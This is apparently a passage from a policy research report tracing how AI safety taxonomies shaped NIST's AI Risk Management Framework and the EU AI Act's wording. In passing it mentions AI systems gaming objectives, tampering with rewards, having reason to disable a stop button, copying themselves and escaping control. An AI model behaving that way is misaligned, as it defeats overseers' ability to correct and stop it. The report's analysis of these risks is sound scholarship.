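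The paper's recommendations had to meet strict conditions, including being clear, compatible with existing standards and possible for an auditor to check. Guidance that failed any condition went on a list for later versions. The main recommendations cover unintended uses, catastrophic-risk factors, human rights and incident reporting. Measuring whether a system's objectives match its designers' goals was listed only as an idea for later. Specification was therefore hard to turn into guidance, even for people who wanted NIST to cover it.

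In a CSET paper, Rudner and Toner had suggested that officials ask what perverse behaviour a system's objective might encourage. UC Berkeley proposed a version of this question for NIST's Playbook in September 2022. The example was a social media algorithm that learns to hold users' attention by showing them extremist content. NIST's framework of January 2023 doesn't include the question, and the Playbook's reading list approaches the problem through research on fairness. Had NIST adopted the question, DeepMind's idea would have reached it through CSET and Berkeley.

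In February 2023, Barrett and colleagues concluded that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risk mostly as a challenge to be aware of, without giving detailed guidance on what to do about it.

### Requests traced to the final text

Both CSET and the Berkeley group also suggested replacement wording, sentence by sentence. Some of it is in the AI RMF almost unchanged.

| Request | Who asked, and when | Final text, January 2023 |
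|---|---|---|
| Say that AI may need more frequent maintenance because of "data, model, or concept drift" | CSET, September 2022 | CSET's sentence |
| Say that human bias also affects how people think about an AI system's purpose | CSET, September 2022 | CSET's wording, with small changes |
| Say that tracking emergent risks will "enhance" risk management, not that organisations "will want to" do it | UC Berkeley, September 2022 | Berkeley's wording |
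| Require evidence of safety for a product "to be deployed", not a "deployed product" | UC Berkeley, September 2022 | "The AI system to be deployed" |
| Change "adversarial use" of a model to "use (or abuse/misuse)" | Barrett and colleagues, April 2022; UC Berkeley, September 2022 | "use (or abuse or misuse)" |
| Restore the passage on catastrophic risk and alignment | Barrett and colleagues, Schuett and Anderljung, April 2022 | Catastrophic risk mentioned, alignment of advanced systems omitted |
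| Add alignment or specification as a principle | Schuett and Anderljung, OpenAI, 2022 | Not added |

The first five cases are about as good as evidence of influence gets in this field. In each, the channel is documented, the wording is specific, and NIST's earlier draft had different content. It is unlikely that two people independently wrote the same sentence about concept drift.

The change to "abuse or misuse" is also partly substantive. GovAI wanted misuse to be a separate characteristic, like safety or privacy, but NIST mentioned it in brackets in a passage on security and resilience. The passage gives organisations a reason to consider misuse but no separate heading under which to record it.

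NIST's staff read these letters closely enough to correct the timing of a safety test, which makes it somewhat more likely that they saw the larger requests and decided against them. They may have had good reasons. Unlike a changed phrase, a new characteristic would have needed a definition, ways of measuring it, and the agreement of many organisations that had never heard of the alignment problem.

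For most changes, the files show only that someone had access to NIST, made a request, and later got something like it. NIST's first draft divided its terms into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. DeepMind had already advised against separating characteristics from principles, and in April 2022 Barrett and colleagues argued that all three classes require human judgment. NIST dropped the classes in August. UC Berkeley praised the decision, while CSET regretted it because the classes had made it easier to compare terms across countries and institutions. We can't tell from the letters whether DeepMind or Berkeley persuaded NIST or whether its staff had reached the same view on their own.

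### People who worked on both sides

Ideas can also move when researchers take government jobs. The clearest American case is Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and in April 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. NIST had finished the AI RMF more than a year earlier, so his appointment can't have influenced it. NIST released its draft profile for generative AI the same month he was appointed, so he had little time to influence the draft but more to influence the final version in July.

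Geoffrey Irving co-wrote Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 taxonomy of risks from language models and later left DeepMind for the UK's AI Safety Institute, where he led research. But the government had published its white paper on AI regulation before it founded the institute, so this connection matters only for the institute's own tests and publications.

The European High-Level Expert Group had weaker links to the taxonomies. Its members included Jakob Uszkoreit, a Google researcher, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early DeepMind investor who had helped found two organisations concerned with existential risk. Neither helped write the three-part split. Tallinn could easily have heard about it, but we can't tell from a membership list what anyone said in the group's meetings or whether the others agreed.

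The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, has a closer connection. In 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. One of them, vice-chair Markus Anderljung, had recommended DeepMind's split to NIST two years earlier. However, his working group dealt with how companies govern themselves, which is not closely related to classifying technical problems.

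The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the Code's group on technical risk mitigation and also chairs the International AI Safety Report. If the Code and the report divide risks in similar ways, it is more likely because Bengio and others worked on both than because both drew on DeepMind.

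## The wording of the NIST documents, draft by draft

Between July 2021 and January 2023, NIST published five versions of its list of the properties that make AI trustworthy. None uses robustness, assurance and specification as its headings, so any influence from the three-part split would have to appear in the definitions.

| Version | How NIST arranged the list | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
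| July 2021, request for information | Eight characteristics and three principles | Listed without a definition | Listed without a definition |
| October 2021, draft taxonomy | Three classes with twelve entries | Working in settings beyond the training setting | A judgement that experts make |
| March 2022, first draft | The same three classes | Low sensitivity to uncontrollable factors | Few or no dangerous failures or conditions |
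| August 2022, second draft | Seven characteristics | Part of "valid and reliable": keeping up performance in varied circumstances | Not causing physical or psychological harm, or endangering life, health, property or the environment |
| January 2023, AI RMF 1.0 | The same seven, reordered | As in August | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment |

NIST's request for information, printed in the Federal Register (2021), listed accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security (resilience) and the mitigation of harmful bias. It also named three principles, which were transparency, fairness and accountability. NIST mentioned harmful uses alongside bias, and wanted the framework to consider risks from intended uses, secondary uses and misuses. By October, misuse was no longer on the list. The following spring, Schuett and Anderljung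 asked for a misuse heading, which NIST had partly proposed in its request.

NIST is a measurement agency, and its October taxonomy sorted the properties by how people can assess them. It classed accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience (or security) as technical, because designers control them directly and a largely automatic process can measure them. It classed explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias as socio-technical, because they need human judgement. Fairness, accountability and transparency were guiding principles, which depend too much on a society's values to measure in the same way everywhere. DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" had instead sorted problems by whether the system had the right objective.

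NIST kept the classes in the first draft of the framework and removed them in the second. In its summary, *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called their removal one of the most significant changes. The second draft listed seven unranked characteristics: valid and reliable, safe, fair with bias managed, secure and resilient, transparent and accountable, explainable and interpretable, and privacy-enhanced. In the final version, NIST moved fairness to the end and made "valid and reliable" the base for the rest.

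### Robustness

NIST defined robustness in three different ways within ten months. In October 2021, it called a model robust if it worked in settings other than the one where developers trained it. NIST compared this to external validity, the social scientists' term for whether a finding holds outside the original study, and warned against using models "off label".

In March 2022 NIST redefined robustness as low sensitivity to "uncontrollable factors", and added that a robust model keeps functioning when one of its components is faulty. This definition is much closer to the older engineering senses of the word. Robustness now also covered whether small changes in the input alter the output, which had been a test of reliability in October.

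By August NIST had adopted the international standards bodies' definition of robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". It gave "generalizability" as another name for robustness and moved the concept under "valid and reliable", next to accuracy.

NIST probably had the word "robust" before it had a definition. It would hardly have needed three attempts at defining the word if it had taken both the word and its meaning from DeepMind or CSET. An executive order of February 2019, quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, told NIST to plan standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". The order came two years before CSET's explainers, but five months after DeepMind's post.

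The contents don't match well either. Attackers belong under robustness in the three-part split, but NIST puts adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". In fact its idea of resilience is the better match, because from October 2021 it covered withstanding attacks and, more generally, unexpected changes in a system's environment or use. Someone looking for DeepMind's idea of robustness in the NIST documents would find more of it under a different word. (The drafters weren't strict about this. In both October and March they also wrote of "robustness to adversarial attack".)

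One sentence does resemble CSET's definition of robustness as staying within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. In August 2022, seventeen months after CSET published its overview, NIST added that a robust system should also minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected environment. But since October 2021 NIST had also been citing the OECD principle that systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk under misuse or other adverse conditions. That principle explains the sentence about equally well, so CSET's influence here is possible but not especially likely.

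### Safety

In October 2021 NIST initially treated safety as a matter of expert judgment, modelled on drug approval, where experts judge safety relative to the state of the art and to what society expects. NIST classified safety on this basis, since no automatic process could make such a decision.

In March 2022 NIST described safety as the absence or minimisation of failures and dangerous conditions. It still classed safety as socio-technical, but its practical advice was about engineering: simulation, testing in the setting where people will use the system, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut down or modify "misbehaving systems" quickly.

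A reviewer at the consultancy Avanade complained that the March draft seemed to cover only physical safety. In the August draft, NIST defined a safe system as one that, under defined conditions, should not cause physical or psychological harm or lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. NIST credited this definition to the same international vocabulary as its definition of robustness. In January 2023, it dropped the words about physical and psychological harm. It may only have been correcting a quotation, but a chatbot that worsens someone's depression is less clearly unsafe under the final definition than under the August one.

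In the final version, AI RMF 1.0, safety became a condition to demonstrate. The framework calls for evidence that the system to be deployed is safe, that the risk remaining after safeguards is within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond its "knowledge limits". That last requirement is close to robustness in the three-part split, but NIST drew on its own 2021 report on explainable AI, which lists "knowledge limits" as one of four principles.

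Safety still involves human judgement, because NIST does not specify how much risk is tolerable. Where laws and sector rules don't set a limit, the organisation decides. In the October paper, the experts on a regulator's panel made the final decision, whereas under the framework the company that built the system may make it.

### The search for specification

In these documents, NIST uses "specification" only in its ordinary sense, as in "legal, regulatory, and ethical specifications", and never in DeepMind's sense. DeepMind's idea might still appear under another name, and "alignment" is the obvious candidate.

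NIST wrote about alignment in several documents, but it kept changing what it wanted to align. The July 2021 request said that AI systems should be "built to align with core values in society". NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) contained the passage, later removed, on aligning ever more powerful systems. In March 2022 NIST asked whether a system's outputs "are aligned with societal values". In January 2023 NIST hoped that responsible practices would align people's decisions about design, development and use with their aims and values, which doesn't address whether the system itself is pursuing the right objective.

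AI RMF 1.0 gives more attention to purposes and objectives. It recommends that organisations document a system's intended purposes and their own assumptions about them, and warns that early decisions about objectives can alter how a system behaves. Before going ahead, an organisation should also determine whether the system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives".

A specification problem arises when a system achieves either its intended purpose or its stated objective, but not both. CSET's hypothetical electricity program made money, as its objective stated, but it switched power stations on and off so fast that turbines broke, and its intended purpose presumably required working turbines. A careful team could discover this by answering NIST's question separately for purposes and objectives. But NIST joins the two with "and", without warning that a system can achieve one and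 not the other, so a less careful team could answer yes on the basis of profits alone.

NIST came closer to the problem in a phrase it later removed. In August 2022 it wrote that gathering a range of perspectives could help organisations understand the limitations of "processes such as proxy development". A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. The Avanade reviewer wrote that it was "not obvious" how proxy development was a limitation. In the final text NIST replaced the phrase with "AI and ML processes", which is easier to read but no longer refers to any specific process.

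The August draft defined an AI system as one that produces outputs for a set of "human-defined objectives". NIST removed "human-defined" in the final framework, so the definition could include a system with an objective that nobody chose, which is a central worry in alignment research. NIST gives no reason for the change and may only have wanted a shorter definition.

The most persistent counterpart comes from social science. In October 2021 NIST asked, under reliability, whether data reflects "what the user intends to measure and not other things". Researchers who design questionnaires and exams call this construct validity. A test of mathematical ability has poor construct validity if its long word problems mostly measure reading. Amazon's recruiting tool had the same fault, because it measured resemblance to earlier staff instead of ability. The March draft kept the question, and both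 later versions list "construct validation" as something to document.

Construct validity covers only part of specification. It deals well with a badly chosen measurement but offers little help with a system that finds an unexpected way to score highly on a reasonable one, as the boat did when it went round in circles for points. AI RMF 1.0 warns that measurements can be "gamed", but it means the measurements people use to assess risk, not the reward a system optimizes.

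### Testing and assurance

The NIST documents cover much of what safety researchers call assurance under the abbreviation TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. If the electricity program's requirements mentioned only profit, it could pass verification and still fail validation.

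NIST spreads these tasks over a system's whole life:

- During design, people check the assumptions behind the system, its data and its measurements.
- During development, they validate the model.
- At deployment, they test how it works with other systems, what users experience and whether it complies with the law.
- In operation, they monitor and recalibrate it, track incidents, look for emergent properties and deal with complaints.

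NIST would ideally have one group test and evaluate a system and another verify and validate it. It also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers. These practices come fairly close to assurance in the engineering sense, since they produce evidence that outsiders could examine. But NIST doesn't ask anyone to assemble that evidence into an assurance case, which would argue that the system is safe enough.

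NIST divides what DeepMind called assurance among three places. Monitoring is part of TEVV, understanding a system comes under "explainable and interpretable", and the ability to shut one down comes under "safe". Researchers had already classified the off switch in two other ways, first under specification and then under assurance.

Control also appears among the actions that NIST recommends, and this part clearly comes from Executive Order 13960. The March 2022 draft followed the order almost word for word in calling for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI applications whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. That sentence remains in AI RMF 1.0 with small changes. The draft also said that benefits should outweigh risks and that "risks can be assessed and managed", which comes from the order too. NIST therefore had an official source for control, the half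 of DeepMind's assurance category that CSET's overview had left out.

In an appendix to the final framework, on how people work with AI, NIST also suggests collecting data on how often, and why, people overrule a system. A hospital that did this might find that its tired doctors almost never reject the diagnostic tool's suggestions, a problem that testing alone would miss. However, NIST lists this among issues that need more research and doesn't make it one of the framework's outcomes.

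### The sources NIST named

In October 2021 NIST compared its taxonomy with the OECD principles, the EU guidelines and Executive Order 13960, and offered it as a simpler way to sort the risks they mention. The comparison is unusually explicit for a government text, but it doesn't show where the eight characteristics came from, because NIST had already listed them in July.

NIST kept the comparison in both drafts of the framework but replaced the European guidelines with the proposed AI Act. The replacement was incomplete at first. In the August 2022 table, the column headed "EU AI Act" still contained "human agency and oversight" and "technical robustness", phrases from the guidelines.

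AI RMF 1.0 has no such table. NIST published it separately as a draft crosswalk and added the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document of October 2022. The *Crosswalk* matches "valid and reliable" with robustness in the OECD and EU texts, and with accuracy and reliability in the executive order. "Safe" has a nearly identical counterpart in every column.

No row in the crosswalk concerns a system's objective. Human oversight and regular monitoring, which were both in the August table, are missing too, although the framework itself covers them. NIST calls the crosswalk an illustration, so they may be missing only because they didn't fit a list of characteristics. But a company that used the crosswalk as a checklist could easily overlook them. NIST also has a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it matches procedures, such as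 risk assessment, rather than kinds of risk.

A crosswalk shows that two lists are compatible, but not that one came from the other. There is better evidence that NIST drew on the official documents. It named them as sources from October 2021 onwards, used their terms for most of its headings and copied at least two phrases from the executive order. The evidence for the three-part split is that DeepMind had sent NIST its definitions, and that one sentence about harm in unexpected settings may derive from them, though it has other plausible origins. The characteristics in the AI RMF almost certainly come from the official documents, with definitions from the standards bodies, though the split may have affected a sentence or two.

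NIST's wording came from official texts, but researchers may still have influenced it indirectly. The OECD and the European group wrote their texts in the months after DeepMind's post, and some of their experts may have read it. If they did, DeepMind's idea of robustness could have reached NIST through either group, but the NIST drafts aren't enough to establish whether it did.

### The twelve risks of generative AI

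Most of the twelve headings in the generative AI profile of July 2024 name something that can go wrong, whereas the characteristics in AI RMF 1.0 are qualities that a system should have. The table lists the headings beside the language-model taxonomy that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2021.

| Risk in the NIST profile | Nearest area in Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities | Malicious uses, loosely |
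| Confabulation | Misinformation harms |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, in part |
| Data privacy | Information hazards |
| Environmental impacts | Automation, access and environmental harms |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity |
| Human-AI configuration, such as over-reliance on a system | Human-computer interaction harms |
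| Information integrity | Misinformation harms and malicious uses |
| Information security | Malicious uses, in part |
| Intellectual property | Automation, access and environmental harms, in part |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, loosely |
| Value chain and component integration | None |

None of the other schemes matches the profile as closely. In the three-part split, attacks on a model would go under robustness, and over-reliance would fit the broad version of assurance in CSET's paper on accidents. Abusive images and copyright have no obvious place in that split or in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of catastrophe would account for the weapons heading, but the profile has no heading for an AI race or for systems that escape control. Brundage and colleagues' digital and political security resemble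 the profile's information security and information integrity, but they cover only intentional harm.

NIST cites Weidinger and colleagues on several of these harms, so its drafters knew the taxonomy. But they didn't reproduce its structure. They listed the twelve risks alphabetically and left out a heading for lost or worsened jobs, which Weidinger and colleagues had included. Anyone listing the harms of language models in 2024 would probably have included privacy, bias and false information even without the taxonomy. The heading on weapons more likely came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which commissioned the profile and emphasized chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

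Weidinger and colleagues could therefore plausibly have influenced particular headings in the profile, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any influence from the three-part split. The two lists are most clearly alike in their approach, since both start from what happens to people.

### A revision and a new name

When NIST published AI RMF 1.0, it promised a formal review by 2028. A political order to change the text came sooner, in the 2025 AI Action Plan, which told NIST to cut references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists this order among the agency's tasks.

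The instruction only partly matches the text of AI RMF 1.0, which contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change". The framework does refer to diversity and equity, most prominently in a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and it asks organisations to assess environmental impact. Misinformation is more prominent in the generative AI profile, where it comes under information integrity. A revision limited to the framework would therefore mostly affect who takes part in decisions about risk. A revision that also covered the profile could weaken some of the headings that most resemble Weidinger and colleagues' work. Neither would need to change the definitions of robustness or safety.

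In June 2026 NIST had a notice on its website that it was revising the framework, and according to an August copy of its *AI RMF 1.0* page, a new version was in progress. The older wording will stay in circulation for some time whatever NIST decides, partly because NIST had released Japanese and Arabic translations by January 2025.

The March slides also use "alignment" in a new sense, to mean agreement with a political party. They list among NIST's tasks evaluating Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Three years earlier, NIST had left the alignment of advanced systems out of its framework.

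The larger change in vocabulary came with the September 2026 Executive Order on Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence. By 30 September NIST had renamed its AI programme the "SI Program" and announced that it was updating its communications "as directed". On the programme's web page, NIST describes its laboratory as having more than 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research", although it did most of that research under the name AI. NIST did not replace the old term everywhere on the page. One heading still refers to using AI to enhance productivity, while the sentence below it refers to using SI.

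Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but federal agencies now apply "super intelligence" even to a program that sorts job applications. When the term appears in a NIST document from late 2026, it is there because the president ordered the agency to change a word. A reader might reasonably mistake it for a sign that NIST had taken up the researchers' concern about such systems.

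## The wording of the EU documents

AI safety researchers might already have influenced the European Ethics Guidelines when NIST compared its taxonomy with them. The High-Level Expert Group published the final guidelines in April 2019, before CSET's explainers, so the group could only have drawn on taxonomies from 2016 to 2018. The AI Act and the rules for general-purpose models came later and could draw on more taxonomies.

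### The 2019 guidelines

The Commission set up the expert group in June 2018, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, and DeepMind published the three-part split that September. The group settled on seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises:

- human agency and oversight
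- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and the proper handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The group used "robust" in two senses. The broad sense appears in its statement that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, where being robust includes taking account of the system's social environment. The narrow sense appears in the requirement of "technical robustness and safety", which the group divided into four parts: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Placing safety under a requirement on robustness reversed DeepMind's classification, in which robustness was a part of safety.

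This requirement covers both attackers and varied conditions, as robustness does in the three-part split. DeepMind's idea of assurance is divided between two other requirements, transparency, which covers explanations, and human oversight, which covers the power to intervene. Specification has no requirement of its own. The closest match is a sentence under general safety that calls for a system to "do what it is supposed to do" without causing harm.

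The December 2018 *Draft ethics guidelines* from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) had ten requirements, with robustness and safety as separate items. After a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the group merged the two and wrote in a new sentence that systems should "reliably behave as intended", even after "potential changes in their operating environment" or when other agents deal with them "in an adversarial manner".

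That is close to what DeepMind calls robustness, and DeepMind published early enough for the group to have borrowed from it. But the draft had already mentioned both hacking and "exposure to unexpected situations", so the group may just have been revising its own text. The word "agents" may not come from DeepMind either, because AI researchers commonly use it for both people and programs, and the group included many AI researchers.

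Two other passages in the draft are closer to AI safety research, and neither is in the final version. One was a request that systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". This is unusual in an ethics document, and it closely resembles scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", where Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that see their reward only some of the time. The other was a footnote warning that AI which repeatedly improves itself "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in.

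The footnote was in a section on long-term concerns, which the AI HLEG draft describes as "highly controversial" within the group. In the final version, the group kept a shorter passage on the subject and noted that many people consider the systems it discusses unrealistic. So at least some members knew the alignment literature and got it into a draft, but they couldn't get the others to agree to it.

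Under the guidelines, developers should also consider abuse of a system by malicious actors, which the draft's requirement on robustness did not mention. According to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, the group was advised by Shahar Avin, who co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. It is therefore plausible that the report influenced the guidelines, though concern about abuse was fairly common in 2019.

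### The Joint Research Centre's report

In January 2020, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a report meant to connect EU policy with technical research. The report, which came out fifteen months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, described robustness and explainability as "key elements for a future regulation".

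The technical part of the report is organised around transparency, reliability and data protection. The report calls a model reliable if it avoids failures caused by unusual cases or by "malicious intentions", which is close to what DeepMind meant by robustness. It also discusses the Uber crash under reliability. The car's software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used the same crash to draw attention to commercial pressure, which the report doesn't mention.

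Hamon and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the 2018 report on malicious uses, but not DeepMind's post. They use "specifications" to mean documentation, such as a record of a model's task, training data and training procedure. They also recognise the problem that DeepMind called specification, and warn that a model that maximises its performance metric may still be "not adapted to the actual problem". They quote the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), and cite a 2017 government strategy for AI as its source.

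The Joint Research Centre's report notes that an attacker can mislead a reinforcement-learning system by corrupting its reward. It cites a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, who all also worked on DeepMind's gridworlds. Their paper covers rewards that are wrong because of a broken sensor or a designer's mistake, as well as tampering. The report cites it under data poisoning, the deliberate planting of false training data, and so treats a specification problem as a cybersecurity problem.

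The report ends with proposals for impact assessments, standard tests of robustness, a catalogue of known vulnerabilities and systems designed from the start to be explainable. Its cover pages carry the usual disclaimer that the report does not represent Commission policy.

### An Act that sorts uses

The AI Act is mainly a product law. Its stated purpose, in the final text printed by the Council of the EU (2024) before adoption, is to improve the EU's internal market through uniform rules and to promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act clearly draws on the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, since Recital 27 names the group and repeats its seven requirements as non-binding principles.

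But the Act sorts systems mostly by what people use them for, rather than by those requirements or by how the systems fail. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A program that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while one that ranks songs generally isn't, even if both run on the same model with the same faults. The provider of a high-risk system has to deal with every kind of failure that the law mentions.

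Rules based on the three-part split would have looked quite different, perhaps with separate requirements for systems that learn from a reward. Sorting systems by use is practical because a company usually knows that it is selling a hiring tool long before it knows how the tool will go wrong, but this approach lacks detail about the risks themselves. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* drew 314 risk categories from 24 government and company policies, and concluded that governments tended to list broad societal risks without the detail found in company policies.

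The Act addresses misuse through risk management. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider risks from both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term comes from product safety law, where the standard example is a customer who stands on a chair instead of sitting on it. It can cover some malicious users, but Brundage and colleagues were mostly interested in people who choose AI as a weapon, which requires different planning.

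### Robustness from 2021 to 2024

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (2023), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that the Commission's April 2021 proposal used the same three words. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) counts seven published versions of the text, starting with that proposal. The parts about robustness changed less across these versions than one might expect.

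| | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Act, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Systems "shall be resilient" | Systems shall be "as resilient as possible" |
| Biased outputs that become new inputs | Provider must address them | Provider must also remove or reduce the risk as far as possible |
| Attacks named | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | The same, plus model poisoning, model evasion and confidentiality attacks |
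| Recital on technical robustness | Limitations of the system, and malicious actions | Limitations of the system and its environment |

Much of this wording can be traced through earlier EU documents. In its 2018 draft, the AI HLEG called for algorithms robust enough to "deal with errors or inconsistencies" and for systems to have a fallback plan. The Commission repeated the phrase about errors and inconsistencies in its February 2020 white paper. Article 15 uses the phrase "errors, faults or inconsistencies" and lists "backup or fail-safe plans" as an option.

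The list of attacks probably came from the Joint Research Centre. Hamon and colleagues had listed three typical vulnerabilities under the headings "data poisoning", "crafting of adversarial examples" and "model flaws". The 2021 proposal has the same three in the same order. Any security researcher would have named the first two, but "model flaws" is vague and rather unusual as a type of attack, and it is hard to see why two sets of drafters would both have put it third. The Joint Research Centre is also part of the Commission, so the channel is about as short as it could be. (Its report grew out of a chapter in a 2018 publication, which might be the original source, but that was a Joint Research Centre publication too.)

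When they introduce model flaws, Hamon and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, and a 2011 paper on adversarial machine learning. "Concrete Problems" is therefore cited in a source one step removed from a binding EU article. But the citation supports a point about attackers, and none of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" involves an attacker, so it doesn't count as influence by the taxonomy.

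The biggest change was in the recitals. In 2021, they described technical robustness as resilience both to a system's own limitations and to "malicious actions", much as in DeepMind's three-part split. By 2024, the recital on robustness covered errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, while a separate recital on cybersecurity covered attacks. The EU's use of "robustness" had thus moved away from DeepMind's. NIST made a similar division by putting adversarial examples under "secure and resilient".

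The remaining wording is closest to the research on distributional shift, or "natural" robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that replaces its X-ray machine, so that the new images differ from the model's training images. Article 15 doesn't name this problem. A new machine is not an error or a fault, and whether it counts as an inconsistency in the environment is a matter of legal interpretation, although the recital's phrase "unexpected situations" would support including it.

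The Act is more specific about feedback loops, where a system's output changes the data it later learns from. For example, a program sends police to one district, they make more arrests there, and the program, trained on those arrests, sends more police. Such a loop can cause a distributional shift, but the clause is meant to address bias, and DeepMind's examples included nothing similar.

### Transparency and oversight

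Articles 13 and 14 cover both halves of DeepMind's assurance, understanding and control, fairly well.

Article 13 requires that an organisation using a high-risk system be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Most of the article is about instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight arrangements. A provider with good enough instructions could probably comply without any of the interpretability research that Rudner and Toner described.

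Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They should understand its capacities and limitations, be able to disregard or reverse its output, and be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They should also stay aware of automation bias, a problem that most of the taxonomies do not name. It is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, as when tired doctors accept a diagnostic tool's mistakes.

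Article 14 combines understanding with control during operation, as DeepMind's definition did, but nearly all of it has an earlier EU source, so the article can be explained without DeepMind. The expert group's 2019 assessment list already included questions for developers about a stop button and overreliance, and EU data protection law had given people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions since 2018.

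Article 14 also differs in substance, because it requires a stop button but does not directly address a system that has a reason to disable it, like the agent in the off-switch gridworld. The drafters presumably had hiring tools and medical devices in mind.

### Purposes and objectives

"Intended purpose" is the term in the Act that looks most like DeepMind's "specification". It means the use for which the provider intends a system, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Medical device law has a very similar definition. Intended purpose differs from specification because it depends on how the product is described. Amazon's recruiting tool had a clear intended purpose, finding strong candidates, and still went wrong.

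Three less prominent passages come nearer to this:

- Article 10 requires providers to write down their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This is construct validity again, as in the NIST drafts, and it would have been a good question to put to Amazon.
- Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include "what the system is designed to optimise for". An inspector with the file could compare that with the intended purpose, much as Rudner and Toner advised officials to do. But the phrase was already in the April 2021 proposal, eight months before their paper.
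- Recital 12 observes that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" in a specific context.

The sentence in recital 12 is the clearest statement of the specification problem in either the Act or NIST's framework. It accompanies a change in the definition of an AI system, which referred to "human-defined objectives" in 2021 and refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" in the final Act. NIST had also deleted "human-defined". The EU's change follows the OECD's revision of its own definition in November 2023. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading alignment researcher, was one of the people who explained that revision on the OECD's website. There is therefore a good case that alignment research affected the EU's definition through Russell and the OECD, but there is no sign that the three-part split played a role.

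None of this obliges a provider to check whether optimising the stated objective leads to perverse behaviour. According to the introduction to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, recitals also aren't binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles.

### General-purpose models

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Lawmakers added these rules during the negotiations, with extra duties for the most capable models, which pose "systemic risk". A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the drafters could no longer sort by use and needed a list of risks instead.

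Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists risks. The copy in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* refers to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and then to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The closing lines, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, include models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, disinformation, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or an industry.

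The recital's immediate sources are diplomatic, though in a sense it does bring alignment research into EU law. The phrase about misuse and alignment is word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the rest closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had issued two days earlier. EU negotiators reached their political agreement on the Act that December. The recital accurately attributes the list to "international approaches".

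The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turned this into something a company can work through. Developers who sign its chapter on safety and security agree to assess four specified systemic risks for their most capable models:

| Risk in the Code | Nearest category in an earlier scheme |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Malicious use (Hendrycks and colleagues) |
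| Cyber offence | Digital security (Brundage and colleagues) |
| Harmful manipulation | Political security (Brundage and colleagues), in part |
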